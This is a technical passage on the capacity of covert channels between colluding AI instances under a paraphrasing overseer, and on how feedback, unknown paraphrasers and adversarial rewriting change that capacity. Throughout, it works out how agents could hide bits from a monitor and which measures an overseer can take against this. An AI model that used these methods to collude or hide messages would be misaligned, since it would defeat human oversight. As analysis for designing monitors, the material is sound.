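Motwani and colleagues proved the semantic ceiling, the entropy of the meanings sent, for a single message without feedback. Combining their model with Massey's measure extends the ceiling to a whole conversation with feedback. This extension is derived from the two results and is not a theorem they state.

Let Mᵢ be the meaning of the i-th message and Tᵢ the text that the paraphraser delivers. The sender can read all the earlier delivered texts before choosing Mᵢ. The paraphraser may take account of its own earlier texts and of all the meanings so far, but it must ignore the wording that the sender used in any message. Then

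I(W;Tⁿ) = Σ I(W;Tᵢ|Tⁱ⁻¹)
≤ Σ I(W,Mⁱ;Tᵢ|Tⁱ⁻¹)
= Σ I(Mⁱ;Tᵢ|Tⁱ⁻¹)
= I(Mⁿ→Tⁿ).

The second line holds because W and the meanings together tell us at least as much about the text as W alone. In the third line W drops out, since it can affect the new text only through the meanings and the earlier texts. The last line is the definition of directed information. Directed information is at most mutual information, which in turn is at most entropy, so

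I(W;Tⁿ) ≤ I(Mⁿ→Tⁿ) ≤ I(Mⁿ;Tⁿ) ≤ H(Mⁿ) ≤ Σ H(Mᵢ).

The hidden information still cannot exceed the entropy of the meanings sent. The code reviewer, with eight faults to choose from, can hide at most 3 bits per message, whether or not it sees how the paraphraser worded its earlier messages.

The conservation law tightens the limit slightly, because it excludes any variation in the sender's choices that comes from the feedback. For example, if the reviewer always named the next fault on a fixed list after the one in the last delivered text, anyone who had read that text could predict its choices. The choices would then carry no hidden information, even if they looked varied.

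An overseer could break the condition on wording by accident. If the overseer gives the paraphraser the whole conversation, including the agents' original messages, a phrase from one original could affect how it words a later message, and the sender would have a way to exceed the capacity limit. Withholding the earlier originals from the paraphraser would prevent this, though some of the current message's wording could still get through.

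### How far below the ceiling the colluders may be

The ceiling limits how far feedback can raise the capacity, but it doesn't rule out an increase. Suppose the paraphraser describes faults so vaguely that the receiver can tell only which of four pairs a fault belongs to. The ceiling is still 3 bits per message, but the capacity is 2. If the paraphraser rewrites each message independently of earlier ones, Shannon's theorem applies and feedback leaves the capacity at 2. If its vagueness depends on what it wrote before, feedback might raise the capacity, but not above 3.

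The formulas that Tsur and colleagues give for channels with memory show how feedback could increase capacity. Without feedback, the colluders choose the best set of input probabilities in advance, whereas with feedback they choose the best rule for reacting to each output. A rule may ignore the outputs, so the colluders keep every option they had without feedback. Feedback therefore can't lower capacity, but whether it raises capacity depends on the channel.

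Motwani and colleagues expected senders to stay below the ceiling partly because language is ambiguous. A sender that saw an ambiguous rewrite in the log could clarify it in its next message, but that message would then carry less new information, as a repeated bit does on the erasure channel. These clarifications would make the conversation more reliable without necessarily raising its rate.

### What the theorem assumes

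The upper limit of nC holds for any memoryless channel with one sender and one receiver. The conclusion that the colluders gain nothing from feedback also assumes that they could have approached C without it. If they couldn't, feedback may help them get closer to C, even though it doesn't raise C. The theorem rests on seven premises when applied to AI instances.

1. The channel has no memory. Shannon noted that his result also holds for some channels with memory, provided the sender can work out the channel's internal state from its starting state and the inputs so far. *Feedback Does Not Increase the Capacity of Approximately Memoryless Surjective POST Channels* (2026) proves that feedback brings no gain for certain channels whose state is their previous output. On other channels with memory, it can raise the capacity.

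2. There is one sender and one receiver. With two senders, feedback can help even on a memoryless channel, because it lets them cooperate. Permuter and Weissman (2007), in *Capacity Region of the Finite-State Multiple Access Channel with and without Feedback*, credit this finding to Gaarder and Wolf.

3. The colluders know the channel. They can choose the best code in advance only if they know how often the paraphraser changes each signal, and an overseer need not tell them.

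4. The colluders share a code. Shannon's theorem compares pairs that have already agreed on what every signal means, so it leaves out the cost of reaching that agreement.

5. A small chance of error is acceptable. Capacity allows errors as long as the colluders can make them as rare as they like. If they insist on no errors at all, feedback can raise the achievable rate on some memoryless channels, though not above C.

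6. The exchange can be as long as the colluders wish. Without feedback, a short exchange may fall well below capacity or have a high error rate.

7. The colluders don't need to stay undetected. The inputs that carry the most information may look unlike honest messages, and C takes no account of the risk of using them.

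## Channels whose capacity feedback does raise

Feedback can raise a channel's capacity if the channel has memory, more than two parties take part, or the parties tolerate no errors. Shannon's theorem does not apply in these cases. The gain is sometimes large, but several channels where one would expect a gain have none.

### Noise with a memory

Engineers have studied the effect of memory most closely in Gaussian channels. The sender transmits a number, the channel adds a normally distributed error, and a power limit caps the average square of the numbers sent. Feedback does not raise capacity if the errors are independent. But if each error resembles the last, a sender that sees the output can subtract its own input, learn the error, and partly predict the next one.

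Suppose each error is half the previous error plus a fresh random term, and the power limit is three times the variance of the fresh term. The capacity without feedback is then about 1.06 bits per use. Kim, in *Feedback Capacity of Stationary Gaussian Channels*, proved a formula for the capacity with feedback. In this case it is −log₂ x, where x is the positive solution of

3x²(1 + x/2)² = 1 − x².

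This gives x ≈ 0.43 and a capacity of about 1.22 bits, a gain of 15%.

As Kim recounts, Cover and Pombra showed that feedback adds at most half a bit per use to the capacity of a Gaussian channel and at most doubles it. Pinsker and Ebert had already established the second limit. Ihara later found channels whose capacity feedback does double, but only by constructing noise whose statistics change over time.

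Text is made of discrete symbols, and discrete noise can behave quite differently. Kourtellaris, Charalambous and Tzortzis (2017), in *Single Letter Expression of Capacity for a Class of Channels with Memory*, contrast the half-bit limit with Alajaji's result for a channel with q symbols arranged in a circle. The noise in this channel moves each symbol a random number of steps that does not depend on the symbol. Feedback does not raise the channel's capacity, however long the noise's memory is.

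Massey's directed information, which bounds what any feedback code can achieve, gives a short proof. Let Zᵢ be the noise on the i-th use. Anyone who knows the inputs and outputs so far also knows the noise so far, so the only remaining uncertainty about the next output is the uncertainty about the next noise. Therefore

I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) = H(Yⁿ) − H(Zⁿ) ≤ n log₂ q − H(Zⁿ).

A sender without feedback already reaches this limit by choosing each symbol independently and with equal probability from all q, because the outputs are then equally likely too. *Feedback Does Not Increase the Capacity of Compound Channels with Additive Noise* (2016) gives the same explanation for why feedback doesn't help.

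In a channel that flips bits in long runs, a flipped bit might have a 90% chance of being followed by another flipped bit, and likewise for intact bits. A sender with feedback can guess each flip and reverse it in advance, which leaves a 10% error rate and a capacity of 0.53 bit. A sender without feedback can achieve the same rate by putting each hidden bit in the difference between two successive inputs. The receiver compares successive outputs and gets the wrong answer only when a run begins or ends, which is also 10% of the time.

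Paraphrasers are rarely this symmetric. If a paraphraser changes "large" to "big" more often than "big" to "large", the noise depends on the input, and Alajaji's theorem no longer applies.

Colluders also can't always use every input equally often. For example, they may have to avoid repeating a conspicuous phrase. In *Feedback capacity and coding for the BIBO channel*, Sabag, Permuter and Kashyap (2017) studied the binary symmetric channel under a similar rule, that the sender may never transmit two 1s in a row. This rule lowers the capacity of the noiseless channel from 1 bit to 0.69. When there is noise, feedback raises the capacity, even though the channel itself is memoryless. The rule makes some inputs predictable, and feedback helps the sender work out how predictable the next one is to the receiver.

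This is a counterexample to Shannon's remark, mentioned in the previous section, that feedback is also useless on channels with memory if the sender can work out the channel's internal state. Here the state is the previous input, which the sender knows. Sabag and colleagues note that two other counterexamples already existed. They prove a gain, but it is small. When the channel flips a small fraction α of the bits, the leading term of the gain is about 0.28 α log₂(1/α), or roughly 0.003 bit per use if α is 0.001.

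### A paraphraser that follows its own last rewrite

A closer model of a paraphraser is a channel whose behaviour depends on its previous output. Suppose an agent can write either "loop" or "iteration". If the agent uses the word from the last rewrite, the paraphraser keeps it. If the agent uses the other word, the paraphraser changes it back half the time for consistency.

With feedback, the agent always knows which word is safe. Its best strategy is to use the safe word 60% of the time and the risky one 40%. The delivered word then changes in 20% of messages, and the capacity is h(0.2) − 0.4 ≈ 0.322 bit per message. Without feedback the agent soon loses track of which word is safe, so one would expect it to do worse.

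Feedback does not raise the capacity of the POST channel, as Permuter, Asnani and Weissman proved in *Capacity of a POST Channel with and without Feedback* (2013). They started from a similar channel, on which a coin toss decides which input is safe from error each time and the receiver sees the toss. That channel's capacity is 0.311 bit without feedback and 0.322 bit with it, if the feedback also shows the sender the coming toss. They expected feedback to raise the POST channel's capacity too, but their numerical results showed no gain.

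The proof compares outputs instead of inputs. Feedback does not raise capacity if a sender without it can produce outputs with the same statistics as the best feedback strategy. In the two-word example, the agent needs a random sequence of choices that gives the delivered word a 20% chance of changing with each message, independently of earlier changes. Such a sequence exists, although each choice in it depends on all the agent's earlier choices.

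With more inputs, feedback can raise capacity substantially. Permuter and colleagues constructed a channel with m ordinary inputs and one reset input. While the channel is open, an ordinary input gets through half the time and otherwise jams the channel. Only the reset input reopens it, but sending a reset while the channel is open jams it. A sender with feedback can transmit ordinary inputs until it sees a jam and then reset. Each attempt delivers log₂ m bits half the time and takes one use if it succeeds or two, including the reset, if it fails. The average is 1.5 uses per attempt, so the rate is (log₂ m)/3 bits per use.

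For m = 1,024 that is 3.33 bits per use, and the best feedback strategy reaches 3.38. Without feedback the capacity is at most 2.78, because the sender doesn't know when to reset. The gain of at least 0.6 bit exceeds Cover and Pombra's limit, so that limit does not hold for discrete channels.

A paraphraser might behave this way if, after condensing one message into a stock phrase, it kept condensing messages until the agent changed the subject. An agent that could read the log would know when changing the subject was worthwhile.

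*Feedback Does Not Increase the Capacity of Approximately Memoryless Surjective POST Channels*, published in March 2026, indicates when an overseer can rule out such gains. It proves that feedback does not raise the capacity of a channel whose state is its previous output if two conditions hold. First, the previous output must change the channel's behaviour only slightly. The limit depends on the channel, and the theorem gives no general figure for it. Second, the best code for the memoryless channel that the real one resembles must use exactly as many different inputs as there are outputs, and no two different mixtures of these inputs may have the same effect. Almost all channels with at least as many inputs as outputs meet the second condition.

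Most earlier examples of channels with memory whose capacity feedback does not raise relied on symmetry, including Alajaji's. The new theorem does not require symmetry, so the result for "loop" and "iteration" was not due only to the symmetry between the two words. Memory may still raise or lower the capacity of these channels, but by the same amount with and without feedback.

The second condition fits a paraphraser well, since a paraphraser usually reduces many possible wordings to fewer. It is less clear that a paraphraser meets the first condition. One that slightly prefers its last choice of word would meet it, but one that fixes a term early and enforces it afterwards would not. The jamming channel also fails the first condition, because one jam completely changes what each input does. The theorem does not cover a paraphraser that reads its entire earlier output either, since the state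 is then more than the last rewrite. None of the experiments described earlier measured how strongly one rewrite depends on another, so they do not show which case is typical. With an ideal paraphraser, feedback still cannot raise capacity above the semantic ceiling.

### When no errors are allowed

Zero-error capacity is the highest rate at which errors are impossible, and feedback can raise it even on a memoryless channel.

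Shannon's example has five inputs, numbered 0 to 4 and arranged in a pentagon. The channel delivers each input either unchanged or as the next number, with 4 followed by 0. An output of 3, for instance, could have come from a 2 or a 3. Two inputs that are not neighbours, such as 0 and 2, never produce the same output, so the sender can use them to transmit 1 bit per use without error. Any third input would neighbour at least one of those two and could be confused with it.

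Using the channel twice allows five messages instead of four. The sender encodes them as 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43. Any two of these pairs differ by two steps in at least one position, so the receiver can always tell them apart. The rate is ½ log₂ 5 ≈ 1.16 bits per use, and in 1979 László Lovász proved that longer codes cannot achieve a higher rate.

With feedback, the sender can divide the possible messages into five equal groups and transmit the number of the group containing the intended message. The output rules out three of the groups. The sender sees which two remain, divides their messages into five new groups, and repeats the process. Each use cuts the number of candidates to two fifths, so the rate is log₂(5/2) ≈ 1.32 bits per use. The rate is slightly lower in short exchanges because whole messages can't always be divided into equal groups. Four uses can distinguish 30 messages with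 feedback and 25 without, and ten uses can distinguish 7,292 with feedback and 3,125 without.

The general formula, as Zhao and Permuter (2009), in *Zero-error feedback capacity via dynamic programming*, restate it, is

C = max_P log₂ [1 / max_y P(G(y))],

where G(y) is the set of inputs that could have produced the output y, and P is how often the sender uses each input. In the pentagon every output has two possible causes. Using the inputs equally often gives each pair a total probability of 2/5, and the formula gives 1.32 bits.

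If the channel delivers the original number and the next number equally often, its ordinary capacity is also log₂ 5 − 1 ≈ 1.32 bits. Here feedback lets the pair avoid errors without losing rate, but does not let them exceed the ordinary capacity. Alajaji's theorem also implies this limit, since the pentagon is a circle of symbols with additive noise.

The formula applies only if some pair of inputs has no output in common. Otherwise the zero-error capacity is zero, with or without feedback. On the 11% channel, for example, any sequence of bits could turn into any other, so the receiver can never be certain which one was sent. As *Why block length and delay behave differently if feedback is present* points out, zero-error capacity depends only on which outputs are impossible for each input, not on how rare the others are.

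A language model normally chooses each word from a distribution that gives every word a nonzero probability. A paraphraser that works this way could in principle turn any two messages into the same text, so its zero-error capacity is zero, and feedback doesn't change that. Some systems exclude very unlikely words, which makes certain rewrites impossible and could allow a pentagon or something like it. Even then, colluders would rarely need zero error, because an error probability of one in a million would serve almost any purpose as well. For long messages, they can achieve that at any transmission rate below ordinary capacity.

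The requirement is also weaker if the pair lets the number of uses vary. On the erasure channel, no fixed number of uses guarantees delivery, because every signal might be lost. But the pair can avoid errors entirely by repeating each bit until it arrives, without lowering the average rate. *The adaptive zero-error capacity for a class of channels with noisy feedback* (2017) describes a general result outlined by Massey. With perfect feedback and a variable number of uses, the zero-error capacity equals the ordinary capacity whenever the channel has a "disprover", an output that some input could produce and another could not.

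Zero-error capacity matters more when an overseer chooses the errors deliberately. Suppose the overseer knows the pair's code and may change any of the bits, up to a fixed fraction. The pair then needs a code that works whichever bits the overseer changes. *Adversarial Channels with O(1)-Bit Partial Feedback* (2023) reviews results showing that without feedback, the capacity is zero once the overseer may change more than a quarter of the bits, but with full feedback it stays positive up to a third. Keeping it positive beyond a quarter requires an amount of feedback that grows at least logarithmically with the number of channel uses, so a few bits are not enough.

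This model assumes the overseer knows more than it probably does. A pair that shares a secret key can use it to shuffle the bits and flip a random half of them. The overseer then can't tell which changes would do the most damage, so its changes act like random flips. Even if the overseer changed a third of the bits, the pair could send about 0.08 bit per use without feedback, with a small chance of error.

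### Several senders or several receivers

Gaarder and Wolf's finding about two senders is associated with the binary adder channel, where each sender transmits a 0 or a 1 and the receiver gets the sum. A program that shows only how many of two reviewers approved a change would be such a channel. The reviewers might use their votes to pass separate hidden messages to a third agent who reads the tally.

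If both vote at random, the tally is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The tally's entropy is 1.5 bits, which is the highest total rate without feedback. The receiver can work out both votes from a tally of 0 or 2, but can't tell who approved from a tally of 1.

If the reviewers also see the tally, each can subtract its own vote and learn the other's. After 1,000 rounds they have sent 2,000 bits, but in the roughly 500 rounds with a tally of 1, the receiver doesn't know which reviewer voted 1. Both reviewers now know what the receiver is missing, so they can act as a single sender and choose any of the three tallies, which conveys log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits per round. At that rate, they need about 315 more rounds to supply the missing 500 bits. The total is 2,000 bits in 1,315 rounds, or 1.52 bits per round.

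Better strategies exist. Permuter and Weissman describe a region of achievable rates that Cover and Leung found and Willems proved optimal for channels where the output and one input determine the other input. The adder channel is one of these. Its best total is about 1.58 bits, just below the 1.585-bit limit for an output with three possible values.

The reviewers gain from feedback because each starts with a message that the other doesn't know. If both already held the same secret, they could coordinate their votes from the start and reach 1.585 bits without feedback. The gain also depends on how the system combines their votes. If it reported only whether the number of approvals was odd or even, the highest total rate would be 1 bit, with or without feedback. Permuter and Weissman proved that feedback brings no gain when a channel adds the senders' inputs and noise modulo a fixed number,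 even if the noise depends on earlier noise. This extends Alajaji's result to several senders.

With one sender and two receivers, feedback can open a channel that was completely closed. In Permuter and Weissman's example, the two receivers get

Y₁,ᵢ = Xᵢ ⊕ Nᵢ and Y₂,ᵢ = Xᵢ ⊕ Nᵢ₋₁,

where Nᵢ is a fresh coin toss and ⊕ is addition with 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. An overseer could create this channel by accident. Suppose it prepares a separate rewrite of every message for each of two readers, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the sender's phrase for the alternative. For the first reader it uses a new toss, but for the second it reuses the toss from the message before.

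Whatever the sender writes, each reader on its own is equally likely to see either phrase. Without feedback, neither can learn anything. But a sender that sees the first reader's copy can work out the latest toss, which will decide whether the second reader's next copy is swapped. If it will be, the sender swaps the phrase in advance, and the second reader gets the intended one. This raises the second reader's rate from zero to one bit per message, while the first reader still learns nothing.

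Feedback would not help a single reader who saw both copies. That reader could compare the first copy of one message with the second copy of the next, which would cancel out the shared toss, so the channel would carry a bit per message without feedback. Feedback helps in the example because it tells the sender something about the noise that the second reader doesn't know. An overseer can prevent this by making a fresh random choice for every copy.

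### When the capacity is zero

Permuter and Weissman proved that, for a broad class of channels with one receiver and one or more senders, the capacity with feedback is zero exactly when it is zero without feedback. This may be the most useful result on feedback for an overseer, because it means that if a paraphraser has reduced such a channel's capacity to zero, showing the agents the rewrites will not raise it.

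Feedback cannot raise the capacity of these channels from zero, because it only helps the senders choose their inputs, and at zero capacity the inputs have no effect on the output. If two input sequences led to even slightly different output probabilities, a sender could signal by choosing between them, and could repeat the signal until the receiver was nearly sure which it was. This would give a positive rate, so if the capacity is zero, every input sequence must produce the same output probabilities.

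The theorem holds for every memoryless channel of this kind. It also holds for channels with memory, if the following conditions are met:

- The channel has a finite number of internal states.
- The states change by chance, in a way that does not depend on the inputs. Their long-run statistics are stable and do not depend on the starting state.
- The feedback is a fixed function of what the receiver gets. It may be incomplete, but it can't contain extra information about the channel.

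It matters that the states don't depend on the inputs, because a sender can then try again after a failure. Suppose every delivered message ends with a random three-digit number, and the overseer permanently closes the correspondence unless the next message quotes it. Messages that quote the number are delivered with their wording intact. A sender without feedback knows only the first number and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing each later one. It can pass a few bits at most before the overseer cuts it off, so the capacity without feedback is zero. A sender that reads the delivered messages can continue indefinitely and hide at least one bit in each. Feedback raises the capacity above zero because it lets the sender avoid a wrong input, which would change the channel permanently.

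The broadcast example is an exception because it has two receivers. The overseer that chooses the worst errors is another, because it picks its changes to defeat the message and no fixed probabilities describe them. Feedback lets the pair communicate even when that overseer may change between a quarter and a third of the bits. The theorem also covers only ordinary capacity, not secrecy capacity, which is the highest rate at which the pair can communicate while an eavesdropper learns essentially nothing about the message. *Secrecy Capacity of Colored Gaussian Noise Channels with Feedback* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2018) cites work in which feedback raises secrecy capacity from zero. Feedback can do this by helping the pair agree on a secret key.

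Few paraphrasers are likely to close a channel completely. Even an ideal one does so only if the semantic ceiling is zero, meaning the agent has just one thing it could say. In the test by Dineen and colleagues, the receiver still did better than chance on paraphrased text, so the channel remained open.

The theorem offers no protection when a channel is only nearly closed. Suppose the overseer in the numbers example responds to a wrong number only by discarding the message, and shows a new number after every message, whether or not it was discarded. The states no longer depend on the inputs, so the theorem applies, but a blind guess occasionally succeeds, so the capacity without feedback is slightly above zero. If each accepted message can carry a choice between two wordings, that capacity is about 0.012 bit per message. A sender that can read the numbers gets every message through and sends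 at least 1 bit each time, more than 80 times as much.

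## When the colluders do not know the paraphraser or share a code

In most of the examples so far, the sender knew how the paraphraser behaved and the receiver knew what each signal meant. Colluding AI instances may know neither, but feedback can help them learn much of both. This is true even on memoryless channels, where, by Shannon's theorem, feedback cannot raise the capacity for a pair that already has this knowledge.

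### One of several possible paraphrasers

A compound channel is one of a known set of channels. It stays fixed throughout the exchange, but the sender doesn't know which one it is. The colluders also don't know how likely each channel is, so they need a code that works on all of them.

Let θ label the possible paraphrasers and let Q be the frequencies with which the sender uses its inputs. I(Q;P_θ) is then the mutual information between input and output when the paraphraser is θ. Shrader and Permuter (2007), in *Feedback Capacity of the Compound Channel*, give the capacity for memoryless channels without feedback as

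C = max_Q min_θ I(Q;P_θ).

The sender has to settle on one set of frequencies, and the colluders can count only on what the worst paraphraser for those frequencies lets through. With feedback the capacity is

C_FB = min_θ max_Q I(Q;P_θ) = min_θ C_θ,

where C_θ is the capacity of paraphraser θ on its own. The sender can now find out which paraphraser it faces and then choose the best frequencies for it. For a finite set of paraphrasers this formula follows from earlier work by Jacob Wolfowitz, who coined the term "compound channel". Shrader and Permuter proved it for infinite sets, with the greatest lower bound in place of the minimum.

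Suppose the sender has four possible inputs, a, b, c and d, and the delivered text always takes one of two forms, 0 or 1. One possible paraphraser turns a into 0 and b into 1, but turns c and d into 0 or 1 with equal probability. The other turns c into 0 and d into 1, but turns a and b into 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each paraphraser has a capacity of 1 bit per message, because a sender that knows which one is in use can send only the two inputs whose outputs are not random.

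Without feedback, the sender doesn't know which two those are. If it uses a and b for a fraction p of its messages, the first paraphraser lets through at most p bits per message and the second at most 1 − p. The smaller of these limits is largest when p is 0.5, so the capacity is 0.5 bit per message. The colluders can reach it by sending every bit twice, once with a or b and once with c or d. The receiver can learn from a short test sequence which copies to ignore.

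With feedback, the sender can start by sending the input *a* twenty times. If twenty 0s arrive, it assumes it faces the first paraphraser, and otherwise the second. The test fails only if the second paraphraser randomly outputs twenty 0s, which happens about once in a million times. The sender then uses only the inputs that work with the paraphraser it has identified. Over 1,000 messages it conveys 980 bits instead of about 500. In longer exchanges the test takes up a negligible share of the messages, so the capacity is 1 bit per message.

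This gain takes only one bit of feedback. The receiver sees the same outputs and could tell the sender which paraphraser is in use, which would add almost 500 bits over the exchange. The result of a joint task carries at most 1 bit, far too little to correct errors message by message. But if the result depended on whether the hidden message arrived, it could be enough to show the sender which inputs work.

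The relative gain has no upper limit. With ten pairs of inputs and ten possible paraphrasers, each preserving a different pair, the capacity is 0.1 bit without feedback and still 1 bit with it. But the gain shrinks if the delivered text shows which pair the sender used, because the choice of pair then also carries information. In the two-pair example, the capacity would then be 1.5 bits without feedback and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits with it.

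This is consistent with Shannon's theorem, because feedback only makes up for the sender's ignorance of the paraphraser. A sender that knew the paraphraser from the start would reach 1 bit without feedback, and no sender can exceed that. Real paraphrasers may well differ in what they preserve. For example, one may reword sentences but leave the formatting alone, while another does the opposite. In the loan summaries that Anwar and colleagues tested, a mild paraphraser removed only one of six encodings, and a sender with feedback could learn to avoid that one.

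### When knowing the paraphraser makes no difference

Feedback does not raise the guaranteed rate if the same input frequencies are best for every possible paraphraser. Suppose the sender chooses between two wordings, and the paraphraser swaps them 5%, 11% or 20% of the time, which gives a capacity of 0.71, 0.50 or 0.28 bit per choice. The sender does best in all three cases by using both wordings equally often, so it has no reason to find out which paraphraser it faces. The guaranteed rate is 0.28 bit per choice with or without feedback.

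*Feedback Does Not Increase the Capacity of Compound Channels with Additive Noise* proves that feedback does not raise the capacity for any set of channels that add noise to the sender's symbol, even if the noise has memory, provided the receiver knows which channel is in use. This extends Alajaji's result for a single known channel. The paper also shows that, under a mild condition on the noise, telling the sender which channel is in use would not raise the capacity either.

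These results depend on a strict definition of capacity, in which the colluders must fix their rate before they start. If the paraphraser in the example swaps only 5% of the wordings, a sender with feedback can discover this and raise its rate to 0.71 bit. *Opportunistic capacity and error exponent regions for compound channel with feedback* (2009) describes a scheme of this kind. Both ends estimate the channel from a test sequence, and the sender uses a code that suits the estimate. They then test the channel again, and the sender signals whether to accept the message or start over. Capacity in the strict sense reflects the worst paraphraser the colluders might face, so it can understate how much they will send through an ordinary one.

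Shrader and Permuter proved that feedback cannot raise the capacity of a memoryless compound channel from zero. A sender that uses all its inputs equally often will get some information through any paraphraser whose output depends on the input. For a finite set of possible paraphrasers, the capacity is therefore zero only if at least one of them blocks everything, which feedback cannot change. The colluders then cannot guarantee any rate in advance, but they may still get messages through if they face a different paraphraser.

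If the channel has memory, even feedback may not let the colluders reach the smallest of the individual capacities. Shrader and Permuter give an example, from Lapidoth and Telatar, of a channel that alternates between good spells without errors and bad spells in which every output is a coin toss. If the colluders knew how long the spells last on average, they could spread each message over many spells and send at least 0.19 bit per use. If they don't know, a bad spell may cover the whole of any exchange they plan, so the rate they can guarantee is zero, with or without feedback. Feedback would show the sender that it was in a bad spell, but the sender couldn't end it.

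### A paraphraser that changes from message to message

An overseer might also switch paraphrasers during the exchange. Information theorists call the channel "arbitrarily varying" if the overseer can choose a different paraphraser for each message, in an order the colluders can't predict. A test sequence is then no longer much use, because the next message may go through a different paraphraser.

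The capacity of such a channel depends heavily on whether the overseer knows the colluders' code. Suppose the sender includes a certain phrase to signal 1 and omits it to signal 0, and the overseer may add the phrase once more. The receiver counts 0, 1 or 2 occurrences, as in the earlier example of the two reviewers' votes. An overseer that knows the code can choose when to add the phrase so that its additions encode a different valid message. The receiver then gets the sum of two messages and can't tell which one came from the sender, so the capacity is zero.

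If the colluders pick their code at random and hide the choice from the overseer, the overseer's additions can do no more harm than coin tosses. The count then has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and 1 bit of that comes from the overseer, so the capacity is 0.5 bit. *A Study on Arbitrarily Varying Channels with Causal Side Information* (2017) sets out the general theorems. Rudolf Ahlswede proved that the capacity with a fixed code is either zero or equal to the capacity with a random one. Later work by Ericson and by Csiszár and Narayan showed that the fixed-code capacity is zero exactly when someone who controls the channel can imitate the sender in this way.

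Feedback can provide the random choice. The sender transmits some random signals, both ends see what arrives, and they use it to select a code. *Achieving the Empirical Capacity Using Feedback Part I* (Shayevitz and Feder, 2008) cites a proof that the capacity with feedback equals the capacity with a random code. The number of random bits needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the exchange, so producing them hardly affects the rate. In the phrase-counting example, feedback would raise the capacity from zero to 0.5 bit.

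However, this model assumes that the choice of paraphraser does not depend on the texts already delivered. A real overseer can read those texts and could work out from them which code the colluders had selected. It could even imitate a sender reacting to the same feedback, which would bring the capacity back to zero. To prevent this, the colluders would need a secret that the overseer doesn't have, such as a key agreed on beforehand.

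### Errors chosen to do the most harm

The overseer in the phrase-counting example could interfere with every message, but an overseer may prefer to limit its changes because rewriting can damage honest work. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Block coding with noiseless feedback*, Berlekamp (1964) studied the adversary from the previous section, which knows the code and may change any bits up to a fixed fraction. The colluders can withstand changes to just under a quarter of the bits without feedback, and just under a third with it.

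The limit of a quarter exists because a code's bit sequences can't all be far apart. In a long list of sequences, two of them differ on average in at most about half their positions, so at least one pair must be this close. The overseer can change half of the positions where that pair differs, which is about a quarter of all positions. This produces a sequence midway between the two, so the receiver can't tell which message the sender meant.

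Feedback lets the sender react to each change, but an overseer that may change a third of the bits can still defeat the sender. Suppose the overseer may change 100 bits out of 300, and take any three possible messages. At each step the overseer knows which bit the sender would transmit for each message. It delivers the bit that matches at least two of them, so each delivery contradicts at most one. Once it has contradicted one message 100 times, it drops that message. From then on, whenever the sender would transmit different bits for the other two, the overseer contradicts the one it has contradicted less often. These two are contradicted at most 200 times in total, so neither ends up with more than 100 contradictions. Either could be the true message, and the receiver cannot tell which.

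The sender can succeed if the overseer changes less than a third of the bits. *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* (Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang, 2022) describes a method by Spencer and Winkler. For every possible message, the sender and receiver count the changes the overseer must have made if that message is the true one. The sender ranks the messages by this count and transmits whether the true message has an odd or an even rank. If "odd" arrives, the count of every even-ranked message goes up by 1, and vice versa. After a starting phase, the sum of the three lowest counts rises by about 1 with each bit sent. By the end, at most two messages can have counts below a third of the number of bits sent, and a further argument eliminates one of them.

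Feedback also improves the rate when there are fewer errors. Shayevitz and Feder describe the capacity with feedback, which Berlekamp and later authors established. If the overseer may change a fraction p of the bits, and p is below about 0.19, the capacity is 1 − h(p), the same as if the errors were random. For example, the channel can carry half a bit per use whether the overseer chooses the most damaging 11% of bits to change or the errors hit 11% at random. Above 0.19, the capacity falls linearly, to about 0.17 bit when p is a quarter and zero when p is a third. Without feedback, the capacity is lower at every p between zero and a third, and *Adversarial Channels with O(1)-Bit Partial Feedback* notes that its exact value was still an open problem in 2023.

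The sender doesn't need to see everything that arrives. Gupta and colleagues proved that the logarithmic amount of feedback mentioned earlier is sufficient as well as necessary. For a k-bit message, the receiver can send back a number of bits proportional to log k, at a fixed number of points in the exchange, and the pair can still get as close to the one-third limit as they like. An overseer would therefore have to remove nearly all the feedback to eliminate this advantage.

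The method is easiest to follow when the overseer deletes bits instead of changing them. The sender repeats its encoded message until the receiver has enough of it to narrow the possibilities to a short list. The receiver then sends back a few positions where the candidates differ, along with each candidate's bits at those positions. The sender can then see which candidate is right and only has to tell the receiver its place on the list. With feedback, the colluders can tolerate the deletion of almost all the bits, compared with half without feedback.

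The one-third limit assumes that the feedback arrives intact. *A New Upper Bound on the Maximal Error Resilience* (2023) notes that much less is known about the case where the adversary can corrupt the feedback too. Gupta and colleagues report that when the overseer's limit applies to all the bits sent in both directions, some code can withstand corruption of slightly more than a quarter of them, but no code can withstand more than two sevenths. These figures count the replies, so they aren't directly comparable with one third. Still, they suggest that an overseer that rewrites replies as well as messages removes much of the benefit of feedback.

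Shayevitz and Feder also dropped the limit on the number of changes. The colluders then can't guarantee any rate, because the overseer might destroy everything. But if the rate can vary, feedback lets them approach 1 − h(f), where f is the fraction of bits that the overseer actually changes. If it changes 11%, they get about half a bit per use. This holds even if the overseer knows the hidden message and everything sent so far, provided it decides whether to flip each bit before seeing that bit. An overseer therefore gains little from being able to make drastic changes unless it makes them, which also harms honest work.

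### What a missing code costs

All these results assume that the colluders share a plan. Even the twenty-signal test works only if the receiver knows a test is under way. Two instances that have never conferred have no such plan, and the earlier code reviewer example shows how much information they are missing.

The reviewer can hide 3 bits in its choice among eight faults if both agents number the faults the same way. There are 40,320 possible numberings. A receiver that considers them all equally likely needs log₂ 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits to identify the reviewer's numbering, and it learns nothing about the hidden bits from the first message.

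This loss is small over a long exchange. If the reviewer sends 100 messages, its choices encode 300 bits. A receiver that doesn't know the numbering still obtains at least 300 − 15.3 = 284.7 bits about them. For example, it can see that the third and eighth messages encode the same three bits, but not what those bits are. The loss never exceeds 15.3 bits, so it tends to zero per message as the exchange grows, and the capacity is still 3 bits per message. But the receiver can't act on what it has learned until it can connect at least some of the faults with their meanings.

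Right-or-wrong signals can make this connection. Suppose the receiver guesses three hidden bits, and both agents then learn whether the guess was right. If all eight values are equally likely, a right guess supplies 3 bits about the numbering, while a wrong guess supplies only about 0.19 bit because it excludes just one value. The average is 0.54 bit. No right-or-wrong signal can supply more than 1 bit on average, so the agents need at least 16 signals to settle the numbering. If the signals are wrong 11% of the time, perhaps because the task can succeed for other reasons, each supplies at most half a bit and the minimum rises to 31.

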